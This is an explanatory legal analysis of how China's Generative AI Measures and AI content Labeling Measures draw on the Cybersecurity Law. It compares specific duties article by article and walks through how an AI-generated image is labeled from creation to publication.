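# How China's generative AI measures and AI labeling rules rest on the Cybersecurity Law

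## What are the two sets of AI rules, and which laws do they cite?

Chinese ministries, rather than the national legislature, wrote most of the rules that govern chatbots, image generators and similar services. One set, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures), in force since 15 August 2023, sets out the duties that companies offering generative AI to the public have to their users and the authorities. Another, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labeling Measures), in force since 1 September 2025, covers how companies and platforms must mark AI-generated content. A Chinese ministry needs a basis in a law or an act of the central government to create such duties, and Article 1 of both measures cites the Cybersecurity Law (CSL), China's 2016 law on network security and online information.

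### The Cybersecurity Law and its regulator

The CSL predates the AI services it now helps regulate. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) took up a first draft in June 2015 and passed the law on 7 November 2016. The vote was 154 to none with one abstention, according to the legislative records in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The law took effect on 1 June 2017. *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), from the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes it as the country's first comprehensive legislation on cyberspace, covering network operators' duties, critical infrastructure protection, personal data and online content. None of its original 79 articles dealt specifically with AI.

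Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law (formerly Article 8) puts the national cyberspace authority, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in charge of coordinating cybersecurity work and related supervision. The CAC led the drafting of both AI measures and enforces them with its local offices, while other ministries act within their own fields.

The Standing Committee amended the CSL for the first time on 28 October 2025, after public consultations in 2022 and 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment raised many fines and changed almost every article number. A new Article 3 on Party leadership moved the articles after it up by one, and a new Article 20 on AI moved those after it up by one more. Old Article 21 on basic security duties is now Article 23, and old Article 40 on user information is now Article 42. The penalties chapter doesn't follow this pattern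 because the legislature merged some articles and inserted others. For instance, old Articles 64, 66 and 70 are now Article 71.

Anything written before 2026 uses the old article numbers, and a few of them remain in later texts. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English version from a research center at Georgetown University, Article 36 still refers to security duties under "Article 21", which is now about publicity and education.

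### Who issued the two measures, and whom they cover

Seven agencies issued the Generative AI Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the text at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, and six other bodies agreed to it: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology and of public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The official text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), is Order No. 15, dated 10 July 2023, and carries the names of all seven heads. The measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 2 exempts a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public, according to the English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial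 Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued the Labeling Measures on 7 March 2025. Under Article 2, the measures apply to online service providers already covered by the Generative AI Measures or by either of two older sets of rules, the Algorithm Provisions on algorithmic recommendation and the Deep Synthesis Provisions on synthetic media. Separate articles give smaller tasks to app stores and to people who post AI-made content.

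### Four ranks of legal text

Each document's rank limits what it can require. The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) governs the top three ranks below the constitution. Laws rank first, and the NPC or its Standing Committee passes them. Administrative regulations rank second. The State Council, China's cabinet, makes them, and the premier signs the order issuing them. Departmental rules rank third. Ministries, commissions and certain other central bodies make them within their own remits, and the head of the department must sign the order issuing them. If a subject falls within several departments' remits, they must either ask the State Council for an administrative regulation or write a rule together, which is probably why the Generative AI Measures carry the names of seven departments.

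In 2023, the NPC let bodies "prescribed by law" write departmental rules, adding to those that already could. *Amendments to China's "Statutory Constitution" of Lawmaking* (NPC Observer, 2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party body with only a nominal state identity.

Normative documents make up the fourth rank. A notice from the State Council General Office (2018) defines them as documents that an administrative body publishes within its powers, that affect people's rights and duties, and that apply generally and repeatedly over a period. The definition excludes regulations, rules, and State Council decisions and orders. Because normative documents affect rights and duties, they are more than advice, but they come with narrower powers than departmental rules.

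Article 91 of the Legislation Law sets the main limit on what a ministry may demand. A departmental rule must concern the implementation of a law or of a State Council regulation, decision or order. It may not reduce the rights of citizens and organizations or increase their obligations unless one of those texts provides a ground. The article doesn't say how specific the ground has to be. A strict reading would require a matching duty in the higher text and let the ministry only fill in its details, while a loose reading might accept a general mandate to supervise a field. The Legislation Law also gives outsiders no obvious way to settle the question. Ministries must file new rules within 30 days with the State Council, the cabinet they belong to, which may modify or annul inappropriate ones. The Standing Committee's power of annulment under Article 108 covers administrative and local regulations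 but not departmental rules, so a ministry that overreaches answers first to the State Council.

The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets more exact limits on punishment. A law may create any kind of administrative penalty, and an administrative regulation may create any kind except restrictions on personal freedom. Under Article 13, if a law or administrative regulation already punishes an act, a departmental rule may add detail, but it must keep to the acts, types of penalty and ranges in the higher text. If no law or administrative regulation exists on the matter, the rule may create only a warning, a circulated notice of criticism or a fine up to a ceiling set by the State Council, so it cannot create penalties such as revoking a license or closing a business.

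Article 16 of the same law bars normative documents from creating penalties, and Article 38 makes any penalty without a legal basis invalid. The State Council's 2018 notice repeats the Article 16 ban and also forbids agencies to use normative documents to increase people's obligations unlawfully. Because the notice forbids only unlawful increases, an agency may still spell out a duty that a higher-ranking text already contains.

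### The two citation clauses

Chinese rules usually open with a citation clause, a sentence that states their purpose and lists the texts they are based on. The two AI measures have different citation clauses, though summaries often treat them as having the same legal basis.

| | Generative AI Measures | Labeling Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Laws named in Article 1 | CSL, Data Security Law (DSL), Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), Science and Technology Progress Law | CSL only |
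| Departmental rules named in Article 1 | None | Algorithm Provisions, Deep Synthesis Provisions, Generative AI Measures |
| How the list ends | "other" relevant laws and administrative regulations | "other" relevant laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules |
| Form of issue | Joint order over the names of seven agency heads | Notice from four agencies to their provincial counterparts |
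| Rank | Departmental rule | Normative document |

The CSL is the only law that both clauses cite. The clause in the Labeling Measures lists it first, followed by three departmental rules and no other laws, as the Chinese text and the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) show. The Labeling Measures draw on the DSL, the PIPL and the Science and Technology Progress Law only indirectly, through the Generative AI Measures, which cite them.

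The difference fits the ranks of the two documents. A departmental rule must be based on higher-ranking law, so the Generative AI Measures list only laws and administrative regulations. A normative document can also draw on departmental rules, and the Labeling Measures do. In the questions and answers published alongside the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), the Chinese text of the Labeling Measures, a CAC official openly acknowledged their lower status. The official explained that three earlier sets of rules had already set labeling requirements and that the new measures, "as a normative document", further detail how to carry them out. In a later answer, the official said the measures set requirements "at the legislative level" and clarify the duties of those who make and spread AI content. But that answer was comparing the measures with the technical standard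 that accompanies them, so it probably should not count as a claim to higher rank. The agencies also issued the measures under a notice, not under the signed order that a departmental rule requires, which supports classing them as a normative document.

Because of that status, the Labeling Measures cannot set their own penalties, so Article 13 refers regulators to the penalties in other laws, regulations and rules. If a labeling duty went beyond what the higher-ranking texts contain, a company could object on the basis of the 2018 notice.

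The issuing agencies use a citation clause to claim authority, asserting that they are implementing the listed texts, which is the first thing Article 91 requires of a departmental rule. The clause does not link specific duties to specific articles. Neither clause cites an individual article of the CSL, and both lists are incomplete because they end with an open reference to "other" texts. The Labeling Measures are more precise in their articles on visible and hidden labels, which cite numbered articles of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

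The list of cited laws can also change during drafting. In Cai (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun compares the April 2023 draft of the Generative AI Measures with the final text. Article 1 of the draft names only the CSL, the DSL and the PIPL. The agencies added the Science and Technology Progress Law to the final text, which Cai found more restrained in its duties and more encouraging towards the industry. The addition fits that shift in tone, but Article 1 does not identify any duty that depends on the fourth law.

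### The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI

Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has had an article devoted to AI, Article 20. Under its first paragraph, the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, advances infrastructure such as training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, and promotes the application and healthy development of AI. Under the second, the state supports new methods of cybersecurity management and the use of AI to protect networks.

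The state is the subject of every verb in Article 20, which is in the chapter on "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity". It places no duties on companies, unlike Article 23, under which network operators "shall" perform a list of security duties. Article 20 also carries no penalty. The article was new in 2025, so any penalty for breaching it would have had to come from the same amendment, and none of the penalty provisions in the amending decision, which Geopolitechs translated in full, refers to Article 20. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), also summarized the article as a statement of state support.

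After the Standing Committee first discussed the amendment in September 2025, some of its members, local authorities and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid growth of AI. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee then recommended adding Article 20 in a report of 24 October, four days before the vote. The committee proposed that the state "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision". The adopted version drops the call for innovation in supervision and has the state promote the "application" of AI as well as its healthy development.

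Chinese commentators nevertheless give the article real legal weight. Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, makes the fullest case in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Zou's *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026) argues that Article 20 gives AI governance "further legal support". It says the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Generative AI Measures already treated development and security as equally important, and that the amendment confirms and fixes in law experience that had been scattered across departmental rules. Cowhig (2026) provides an English translation, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. Fang Yu, a vice-chair of the Internet Society of China's data security committee, goes further in Legal Daily's *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革* (2026). He calls the CSL an important higher-law basis and says its AI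 article frames the legal boundaries of AI governance. Wei Ping's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) says the article turns the national AI strategy into legal norms for the first time.

The texts support Zou's argument for only part of the rules. When Article 20 took effect, the Generative AI Measures had been in force for more than two years and the Labeling Measures for four months. The agencies that cited the CSL in 2023 and in March 2025 cannot have meant Article 20, which did not yet exist, and under Article 104 of the Legislation Law new provisions do not normally apply retroactively. Zou's word "confirm" also implies that the rules came before the article.

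The legislature also confirmed less than the phrase "governance experience" suggests. Article 3 of the Generative AI Measures gives equal weight to development and security, and under Articles 5 and 6 the state encourages work on algorithms and promotes shared training data and computing resources. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law closely matches these passages, but it has no counterpart to the measures' chapter on what providers must do, from labeling images to handling complaints. The article therefore gives those duties no new support.

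An agency writing a future departmental rule on AI could plausibly argue that it is implementing Article 20's words about strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment" and "security supervision", and so meet the first condition of Article 91. It is doubtful that these words are also enough to justify new obligations on companies, since they describe what the state will do without specifying what anyone else must do. Fang's description of the CSL as a higher-law basis does not depend on them, because it can rest on the law's older articles, which place duties directly on the companies that run networks.

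## Which duties in the generative AI measures come from the Cybersecurity Law?

The older articles of the CSL apply to AI companies through the law's definition of a "network operator", the party that bears most of its duties. The CSL defines a network operator as the owner or manager of a network, or the provider of a network service, and a network as a system of computers or other terminals that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. A company that offers a chatbot through a website or an app provides a service over such a system, so it is a network operator. Article 22 of the Generative AI Measures defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to provide services, including through programming interfaces that let other companies build on a model. This definition clearly falls within the CSL's, although the Measures don't state the connection.

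The definition is Article 76 in the *Translation* (2018) of the original law by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, and CSET keeps that number in its version of the amended law. The official number may now be 78, because the amending decision, in Geopolitechs' translation, renumbers the article just before the definition from 75 to 77.

A provider must meet the duties in the Cybersecurity Law (CSL) whether or not a ministry's rules repeat them. A company that builds a model only for internal use falls outside the Generative AI Measures, but the CSL still applies because the company runs a network.

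### Comparing the two texts

In its official Q&A on the Generative AI Measures, the government said they implement "relevant provisions" of the CSL and the three other laws that Article 1 cites. It did not list the provisions, so the links between articles are inferences from their wording. In the table, a "restated" duty requires the same thing as the CSL, with at most some added detail. An "extended" duty builds on a CSL duty but goes further. A "new" duty has no counterpart among the CSL duties that bind ordinary network operators, though it may come from another text.

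| Subject | Generative AI Measures | CSL (old number) | Grade | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned content | Art. 4 | Art. 13 (12) | Restated | Covers generating as well as spreading |
| Core socialist values | Art. 4 | Art. 7 (6) | New | CSL addresses only the state |
| Training data quality | Art. 7 | None | New | |
| Data annotation | Art. 8 | None | New | |
| Online information security | Art. 9 | Chapter IV | Restated | General reference |
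| Content producer's responsibility | Art. 9 | None | New | Comes from a 2019 CAC rule |
| User data | Art. 11 | Arts. 42–45 (40–43) | Extended | Covers prompts and usage records |
| Stable service | Art. 13 | Art. 11 (10) | Restated | |
| Illegal content | Art. 14 | Art. 49 (47) | Extended | Covers model output and adds retraining |
| Complaint channels | Art. 15 | Art. 51 (49) | Restated | Adds response times and feedback |
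| Security assessment, algorithm filing | Art. 17 | None | New | Come from other rules |
| Inspections | Art. 19 | Art. 51 (49) | Extended | Covers training data and algorithms |
| Foreign services | Art. 20 | Art. 52 (50) | Extended | Covers whole services |

The Generative AI Measures match the CSL most closely on banned content. Both texts prohibit inciting subversion or separatism, advocating terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, and violent or obscene material. The CSL prohibits false information that disrupts the economic or social order, while the Measures refer more broadly to "fake and harmful information". However, the Measures limit the whole list to content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, which leaves the ministries little room to add bans of their own. The Chinese text of the Measures forbids people to "generate" such content, whereas the CSL forbids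 them to use networks for activities such as spreading it.

The same article requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values". Article 7 of the CSL uses that phrase, but it says the state promotes those values, so a company's duty to uphold them does not come from that law.

The Cybersecurity Law and the Generative AI Measures both require a working channel for complaints and prompt handling of them. The Measures also require providers to publish their procedure and response times and to tell people the outcome. Departmental rules normally add this kind of detail to a law.

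### Illegal content, from user posts to model output

Article 49 of the CSL, which suits a forum or a social network, requires network operators to manage the information their users publish. When they find information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, they must immediately stop transmitting it, remove it, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report it to the authorities.

Article 49 fits a chatbot's answer less well. The user writes only the prompt, the model produces the text, and perhaps nobody else sees it. The article opens with information "published by their users", but its removal duty refers to prohibited information without repeating that condition. It could therefore require operators to remove only prohibited information that users post, or any prohibited information they find on their service.

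The Algorithm Provisions adopted something like the wide reading before chatbots became popular. Article 9, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), lists almost the same steps as the CSL but applies them to any "unlawful information" that a provider discovers. The rules also cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms.

Article 14 of the Generative AI Measures explicitly requires providers of public AI services that discover illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and to remove it. They must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities.

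The CSL has no duty equivalent to retraining. Deleting a forum post usually removes that copy permanently, but after a chatbot's answer is deleted, the model is unchanged and may give the same answer again. Further training makes a repeat less likely. The closest CSL provision is Article 24 (formerly Article 22), which requires providers of network products and services to remedy "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks", but only a generous reading would count a banned sentence as a security defect.

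The April 2023 draft was stricter. Its Article 15 gave providers three months to prevent the same content from appearing again, through retraining or similar methods (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2023). Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, count the removal of this requirement among the changes that relaxed providers' obligations. The final text still lists retraining as a way to correct the model, but sets no deadline and does not require providers to guarantee that the content won't return.

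Article 14's paragraph on illegal content does not mention keeping records, but Article 49 of the CSL requires it. Article 52 of the CSL (formerly Article 50) also lets the authorities order a network operator to stop transmitting prohibited information and delete it, regardless of who wrote it. A regulator could therefore use the CSL against a chatbot's output even on the narrow reading of Article 49, but it would have to issue an order first.

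Article 14 also covers people who use the service for illegal activities. Providers must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, as the law and the user agreement allow, then keep records and report them. Article 50 of the CSL (formerly Article 48) imposes a similar duty to stop serving users, but only on services that send electronic information or offer app downloads, and only where users spread malicious programs or prohibited information. The Generative AI Measures extend the duty to every provider they cover and to illegal activity in general.

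### Inspections and foreign services

The general duty to cooperate with lawful inspections comes from Article 51 of the CSL, which does not list what network operators must disclose. Article 19 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their annotation rules and how their algorithms work. Providers must also give inspectors the necessary technical and data support, a requirement whose wording closely follows Article 28 of the Algorithm Provisions.

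How much a provider must hand over under Article 19 is open to dispute. The article requires an explanation of the training data and algorithms, plus "necessary" support, which might include access to the data if an inspector can show a need for it. Sun and Zeng read it as explicitly requiring the data and algorithms themselves, where the draft had required only descriptions, but the wording is less definite than that.

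Article 20 of the Generative AI Measures gives the CAC a power over services from outside mainland China, rather than giving providers a duty. If one of these services does not comply with Chinese laws, administrative regulations or the measures themselves, the CAC notifies other bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures". The draft had no such article. Sun and Zeng link its addition to people in China who were getting around foreign companies' limits on Chinese users. For example, ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but logins were on sale on the shopping site Taobao soon after its release.

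Sun and Zeng also note that Article 20 resembles what is now Article 52 of the CSL, under which the authorities arrange for prohibited information from abroad to be blocked. But Article 52 covers only particular information that is illegal under a law or an administrative regulation. Article 20 applies to a whole service, and a breach of the Generative AI Measures is enough to trigger it. On its wording, the CAC could act against a foreign image generator that produces nothing illegal but fails to label its pictures.

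### The general duty in Article 9

Article 9 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to fulfill "online information security obligations", but doesn't define these or cite a law. Sun and Zeng place them in Chapter IV of the CSL, which has almost the same name and now runs from Article 42 to Article 52. Their reading is convincing, but it adds little to what providers must do, because as network operators they already owe the duties in that chapter, including those on user data, illegal content and complaints.

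Article 9 also makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", a more demanding role that does not appear in the CSL. Sun and Zeng trace the term to the CAC's 2019 provisions on the "online information content ecosystem", which treat content producers, platforms and users as separate groups. They think it is still unclear how the term applies to AI, because the provider runs the model but the user prompts it for a particular text. The draft used "generated content producers" instead, a term that no earlier rule had defined.

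The draft also cited the CSL in requiring providers to check their users' real identities. The final text dropped this requirement, as the Library of Congress reported, but Article 26 of the CSL (formerly Article 24) still imposes it on network operators that provide services such as "information publication or instant messaging". An AI app that lets people publish their creations probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that only answers its user in private does. The agencies avoided deciding that question by deleting the clause.

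### Personal information and training data

The CSL has its own broad rules on data security and personal information, partly because it came before both the Data Security Law (DSL) and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), as datenschutz notizen's *China's Revised Cybersecurity Law* (2025) explains. Under Articles 42 to 45, network operators must keep user information confidential, collect only what relates to their service, obtain consent, and delete or correct data when a person has grounds to ask.

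Article 11 of the Generative AI Measures overlaps with much of this. It protects what users type and the records of their use, and it bans collecting unnecessary personal information. Providers must also answer requests to see, copy or supplement personal information, which Article 45 of the CSL does not mention. These additions most likely come from the PIPL, the only law the measures cite that is specifically about personal information.

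The rule on consent for training data provides stronger evidence. Article 43 of the CSL (formerly Article 41) requires network operators to obtain consent and gives no alternative. Article 7 of the Generative AI Measures accepts either consent or another situation that laws and administrative regulations provide for. The ministries could not have taken that alternative from Article 43, so they must have relied on another law, and the PIPL is again the obvious candidate. The 2025 amendment has since added a paragraph to Article 42 of the CSL that expressly requires network operators handling personal information to comply with the PIPL and the Civil Code as well.

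The DSL is harder to connect to a particular duty. Article 7 requires providers to follow the other provisions of the CSL, the DSL and the PIPL when they handle training data, but it doesn't cite specific articles. The draft named only the CSL here, followed by "other such laws and regulations". In the questions and answers, the government said one purpose of the measures was to further regulate data processing. The DSL is therefore probably meant to cover the handling of training data in general, including data that isn't about people. The CSL mainly protects data from leaks, theft and tampering, through duties such as backup and encryption in Article 23, and doesn't regulate which data a company may use to train a model.

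Article 7 does not mention the Science and Technology Progress Law, which appears only in the citation clause and in Article 21, on penalties. The law probably supports Articles 5 and 6, which encourage companies but do not oblige them to do anything. The agencies added both articles and the references to the law in the final text.

### Security assessment and algorithm filing

Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that can shape opinion or mobilize the public. Providers of these services must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The draft would have required both from every provider before it served the public. By 4 September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed filings and received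 approval to offer their services. Sun and Zeng caution that some may have filed voluntarily.

The filing duty in Article 17 of the generative AI measures comes from the Algorithm Provisions, which the article cites. Under Article 24 of those provisions, a company has 10 working days from the start of its service to submit details such as the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the materials are complete. The Algorithm Provisions cite the CSL, the DSL, the PIPL and an administrative regulation on internet information services, but the CSL contains no duty to file an algorithm.

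Article 17 refers only to "relevant state provisions" for the security assessment. These are almost certainly the CAC's 2018 provisions on assessing services that can influence public opinion, because the draft named them and the final text still uses their description of those services. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the provisions cite the CSL first, followed by two older sets of internet rules.

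A company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body to do it. The company must assess a new service and submit the report before launch. It must assess the service again if the service's influence on the public changes greatly, for example because of new technology or a growing user base. Local cyberspace and police authorities review the report and can inspect the company or order a new assessment.

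Much of the assessment covers duties that the CSL already imposes, such as verifying users' identities, keeping logs, handling unlawful information and complaints, and assisting the police. DigiChina described the 2018 provisions as adding self-inspection requirements but no new substantive limits on content or services. An ordinary chatbot company's duty to carry out the assessment, however, comes from the 2018 provisions. Article 40 of the CSL (formerly Article 38) requires regular security testing only from operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and transport networks.

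### Duties without a clear source in the cited laws

Some of the duties most specific to AI have no evident basis in the CSL. Article 7 requires "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data and increase its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 8 requires providers to write clear rules for annotators, who label training data by hand, and to train them, assess the quality of their work and check samples of it. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms and choose data, and to keep minors from relying too heavily on AI. The CSL prohibits advocating ethnic discrimination, but that rule covers what people spread online, not how they build a model.

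DigiChina called the draft's rules on training data and accuracy "novel". The draft would have required providers to be able to "ensure" that their data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Sun and Zeng describe the final version as a move from a duty of result to a duty of conduct, which they welcome as realistic. Models depend heavily on material from the internet, and no company could guarantee that all of it is accurate. The Library of Congress also noted that the agencies removed the draft's statement that providers were responsible for the legality of their data sources. But Article 7 still requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, so this change may be smaller in practice than it looks.

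The softer wording makes the duty on data quality easier to meet but doesn't give it a legal basis. A ministry defending the duty could cite Article 11 of the CSL, which requires anyone providing services through networks to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to keep them secure and prevent illegal activity. Removing banned material from a training set might count as such a measure. A demand for objective or diverse data is much harder to justify this way, since a model trained on narrow data can be secure and break no law. The annotation rules are somewhat easier to justify where they help keep illegal content out of a model's answers, but Article 8 of the generative AI measures applies to all manual annotation, whatever its purpose.

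## Where does the duty to label AI content come from?

The duty to label AI-generated content comes from three departmental rules: the Algorithm Provisions, the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Generative AI Measures. The details are in the Labeling Measures, which are a lower-ranking normative document, and in a mandatory national standard. The Cybersecurity Law (CSL) contains no such duty. CSET's translation of the full amended text does not mention these labels, even in Article 20, which covers AI.

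The CAC's published answers on the Labeling Measures give the same account. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the firm's blog Inside Privacy (2025), also describe the measures as implementing the three rules. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* (2025) reports that Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, also stressed the measures' continuity with those rules.

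### How the duty grew

The Algorithm Provisions, in force since March 2022, deal with synthetic content already online. Under Article 9, a provider that discovers algorithm-generated content without a label must add one before the content can continue to spread. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translate the label as "an indicator", but the Chinese text requires a conspicuous one. The article does not require providers to look for unlabeled content, and it does not specify the label's form.

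The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect in January 2023, moved the labeling duty to the point where content is made. AGORA's English text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), sets out two separate labeling duties. Article 16 requires providers to use technical means to mark everything their users generate or edit, in a way that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public. Article 18 bans anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either mark.

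Article 17 lists the services it covers, including chatbots that imitate people, voice cloning, face swapping and realistic virtual scenes. A program that draws landscapes fits only the catch-all at the end of the list, which covers other services that "generate or significantly alter information content". Its provider must label the result only if it might mislead people. Providers of services outside the list must offer a labeling function and tell users that they may use it.

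Article 12 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to label images, videos and other generated content in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. This confirms that companies offering generative AI to the public must follow those earlier provisions, but it creates no new type of label.

The Labeling Measures then expand these short clauses into rules covering content from the generator to the platform. They call Article 17's conspicuous label an "explicit label" and Article 16's technical mark an "implicit label", which goes in the metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file. They also impose duties on platforms, users and app stores. Generators must explain their labels in the user agreement and submit labeling materials when they file algorithms or undergo security assessments.

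The national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical details, such as the wording and size of a visible label. China's market regulator and standards agency issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on the same day as the Labeling Measures. Its introduction names the Labeling Measures as its basis, although they came out a week after the standard. It does not name the CSL.

A national standards committee had already proposed some of these details in August 2023, in a draft practice guide open for comment for three days. Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) reports that the draft called for a notice such as "AI-Generated" at least 20 pixels high or covering at least 0.3% of the screen. Such guides still supplement the measures and the mandatory standard. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network management technology bureau, described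 the three together as China's labeling framework in an article summarized in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026).

### One image, from creation to publication

Geopolitechs reported that an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble spread widely online after an earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, in January 2025. If someone made a similar picture today, the company that runs the image generator would be the first to label it.

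A realistic disaster picture might mislead the public, so Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions applies and the generator must add an explicit label. An annex to the standard supports this reading by listing text-to-image services among the typical cases, though the annex is only informative. The label must be text that mentions both AI and generation or synthesis, for example "AI生成" ("AI-generated"). It must be legible and sit at an edge or corner of the picture. Its characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 50 pixels for a 1,000 by 1,500 pixel image. If the user can download the picture, the file must carry the label.

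The generator must also add an implicit label, whether or not the picture could mislead anyone. Under Article 5 of the Labeling Measures, this label states that the content is AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The standard puts this information in a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The field also reserves space for security information, such as a digital signature that can reveal tampering.

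The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are hidden in the picture itself. The CAC official said that watermarks in multimedia files and implicit labels inside text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

When the user posts the picture on a social network, Article 10 requires them to declare that it is AI-generated and to label it with the platform's tool. The platform must provide that tool, remind users to make the declaration, and check the file's metadata. Article 6 determines what the platform tells viewers.

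| What the platform finds | Notice beside the post | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but a declaration by the user | Possibly AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |

In each case, the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. If the platform finds no sign of AI, Article 6 does not require a notice.

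The notice a platform adds depends on which evidence survives, so the same picture can receive different notices. A screenshot, for example, usually loses the original metadata. If the user declares that the screenshot is AI-generated, the notice says it is "possibly" AI-generated. If the user says nothing but the platform spots the AI label in the corner, the notice says "suspected" instead. An anonymous lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs expected the division of responsibility to depend partly on how reliable and tamper-resistant metadata and watermarks are.

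### Where the Labeling Measures go beyond the older rules

Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions applies once a provider discovers unlabeled content, whereas Article 6 of the Labeling Measures requires platforms to check for it. According to Zhang, the drafters gave considerable attention to what platforms should do when users upload content without the necessary labels. The CAC can reasonably defend the check as a way to carry out the older duty in Article 9, since a platform that never checked would rarely discover unlabeled content.

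The user's duty to declare AI content has a weaker basis. None of the three departmental rules expressly imposes it, and Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions only requires some providers to tell users that they "may" add labels. Because a normative document may not unlawfully increase people's obligations, this duty is probably the part of the Labeling Measures most open to challenge.

Article 10 of the Labeling Measures also adds forging labels and supplying tools for tampering to the acts that Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions prohibits. But Article 10 covers only "malicious" conduct, a limit that Article 18 lacks.

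Article 9 of the Labeling Measures lets a provider supply a file without an explicit label when a user requests it, as a designer might to keep text off a picture. The user agreement must make clear that the user is responsible for labeling the content and for how it is used. The provider must also keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. The implicit label must still stay in the metadata.

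Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions has no such exception, and a normative document cannot amend a departmental rule. The CAC answered that content must carry an explicit label when it reaches the public, and that the user must declare and label the file before publishing it. On that reading, a file delivered only to the person who requested it cannot yet mislead the public. This argument is convincing for a designer's draft, but less so if a provider hands over a realistic fake knowing that the user plans to post it unlabeled.

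App stores check the service rather than individual pictures. Under Article 7 of the labeling rules, a store reviewing an app must ask whether the app offers AI generation and, if so, check its labeling materials. Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions already required stores to review apps before listing them and to check matters such as security assessments and filings. Article 7 adds labeling to that review.

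### Indirect links to the Cybersecurity Law

Some CSL articles could still support parts of the labeling system. These links are inferred from the articles' wording and do not appear in the Labeling Measures, the CAC's published answers or the national standard.

The CSL's closest link to the labeling duty is Article 24, which requires network products and services to comply with the mandatory requirements of "relevant national standards". An online image generator is a network service, and GB 45438-2025 is a mandatory national standard with "Cybersecurity technology" in its title. A provider whose label text is smaller than the standard allows therefore arguably breaches the CSL as well. The legislature wrote this clause years before the standard existed, which suggests that it meant the clause to cover later standards.

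This argument has two weaknesses. First, the CSL defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and protecting their data, and a notice telling viewers that a picture is synthetic does neither. A company could therefore argue that the standard is not "relevant" to Article 24, despite its title. Second, the standard sets out how to label, while the duty to label particular content comes from the departmental rules. Article 24 can strengthen the technical requirements, but it is a poor substitute for Articles 16 and 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and the CSL's penalty clause for Article 24 does not list breach of a standard as a punishable act.

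Article 11 of the CSL sets a general duty to keep networks secure and prevent online crime, and it also requires compliance with mandatory national standards. Labels could help prevent fraud that uses cloned voices or faces, and Article 12 of the Labeling Measures directs providers to share labeling information to help combat crime. Crime prevention therefore connects labels to the CSL better than network stability does. But the link is looser than the one through Article 24, because many labeled pictures have nothing to do with security or crime.

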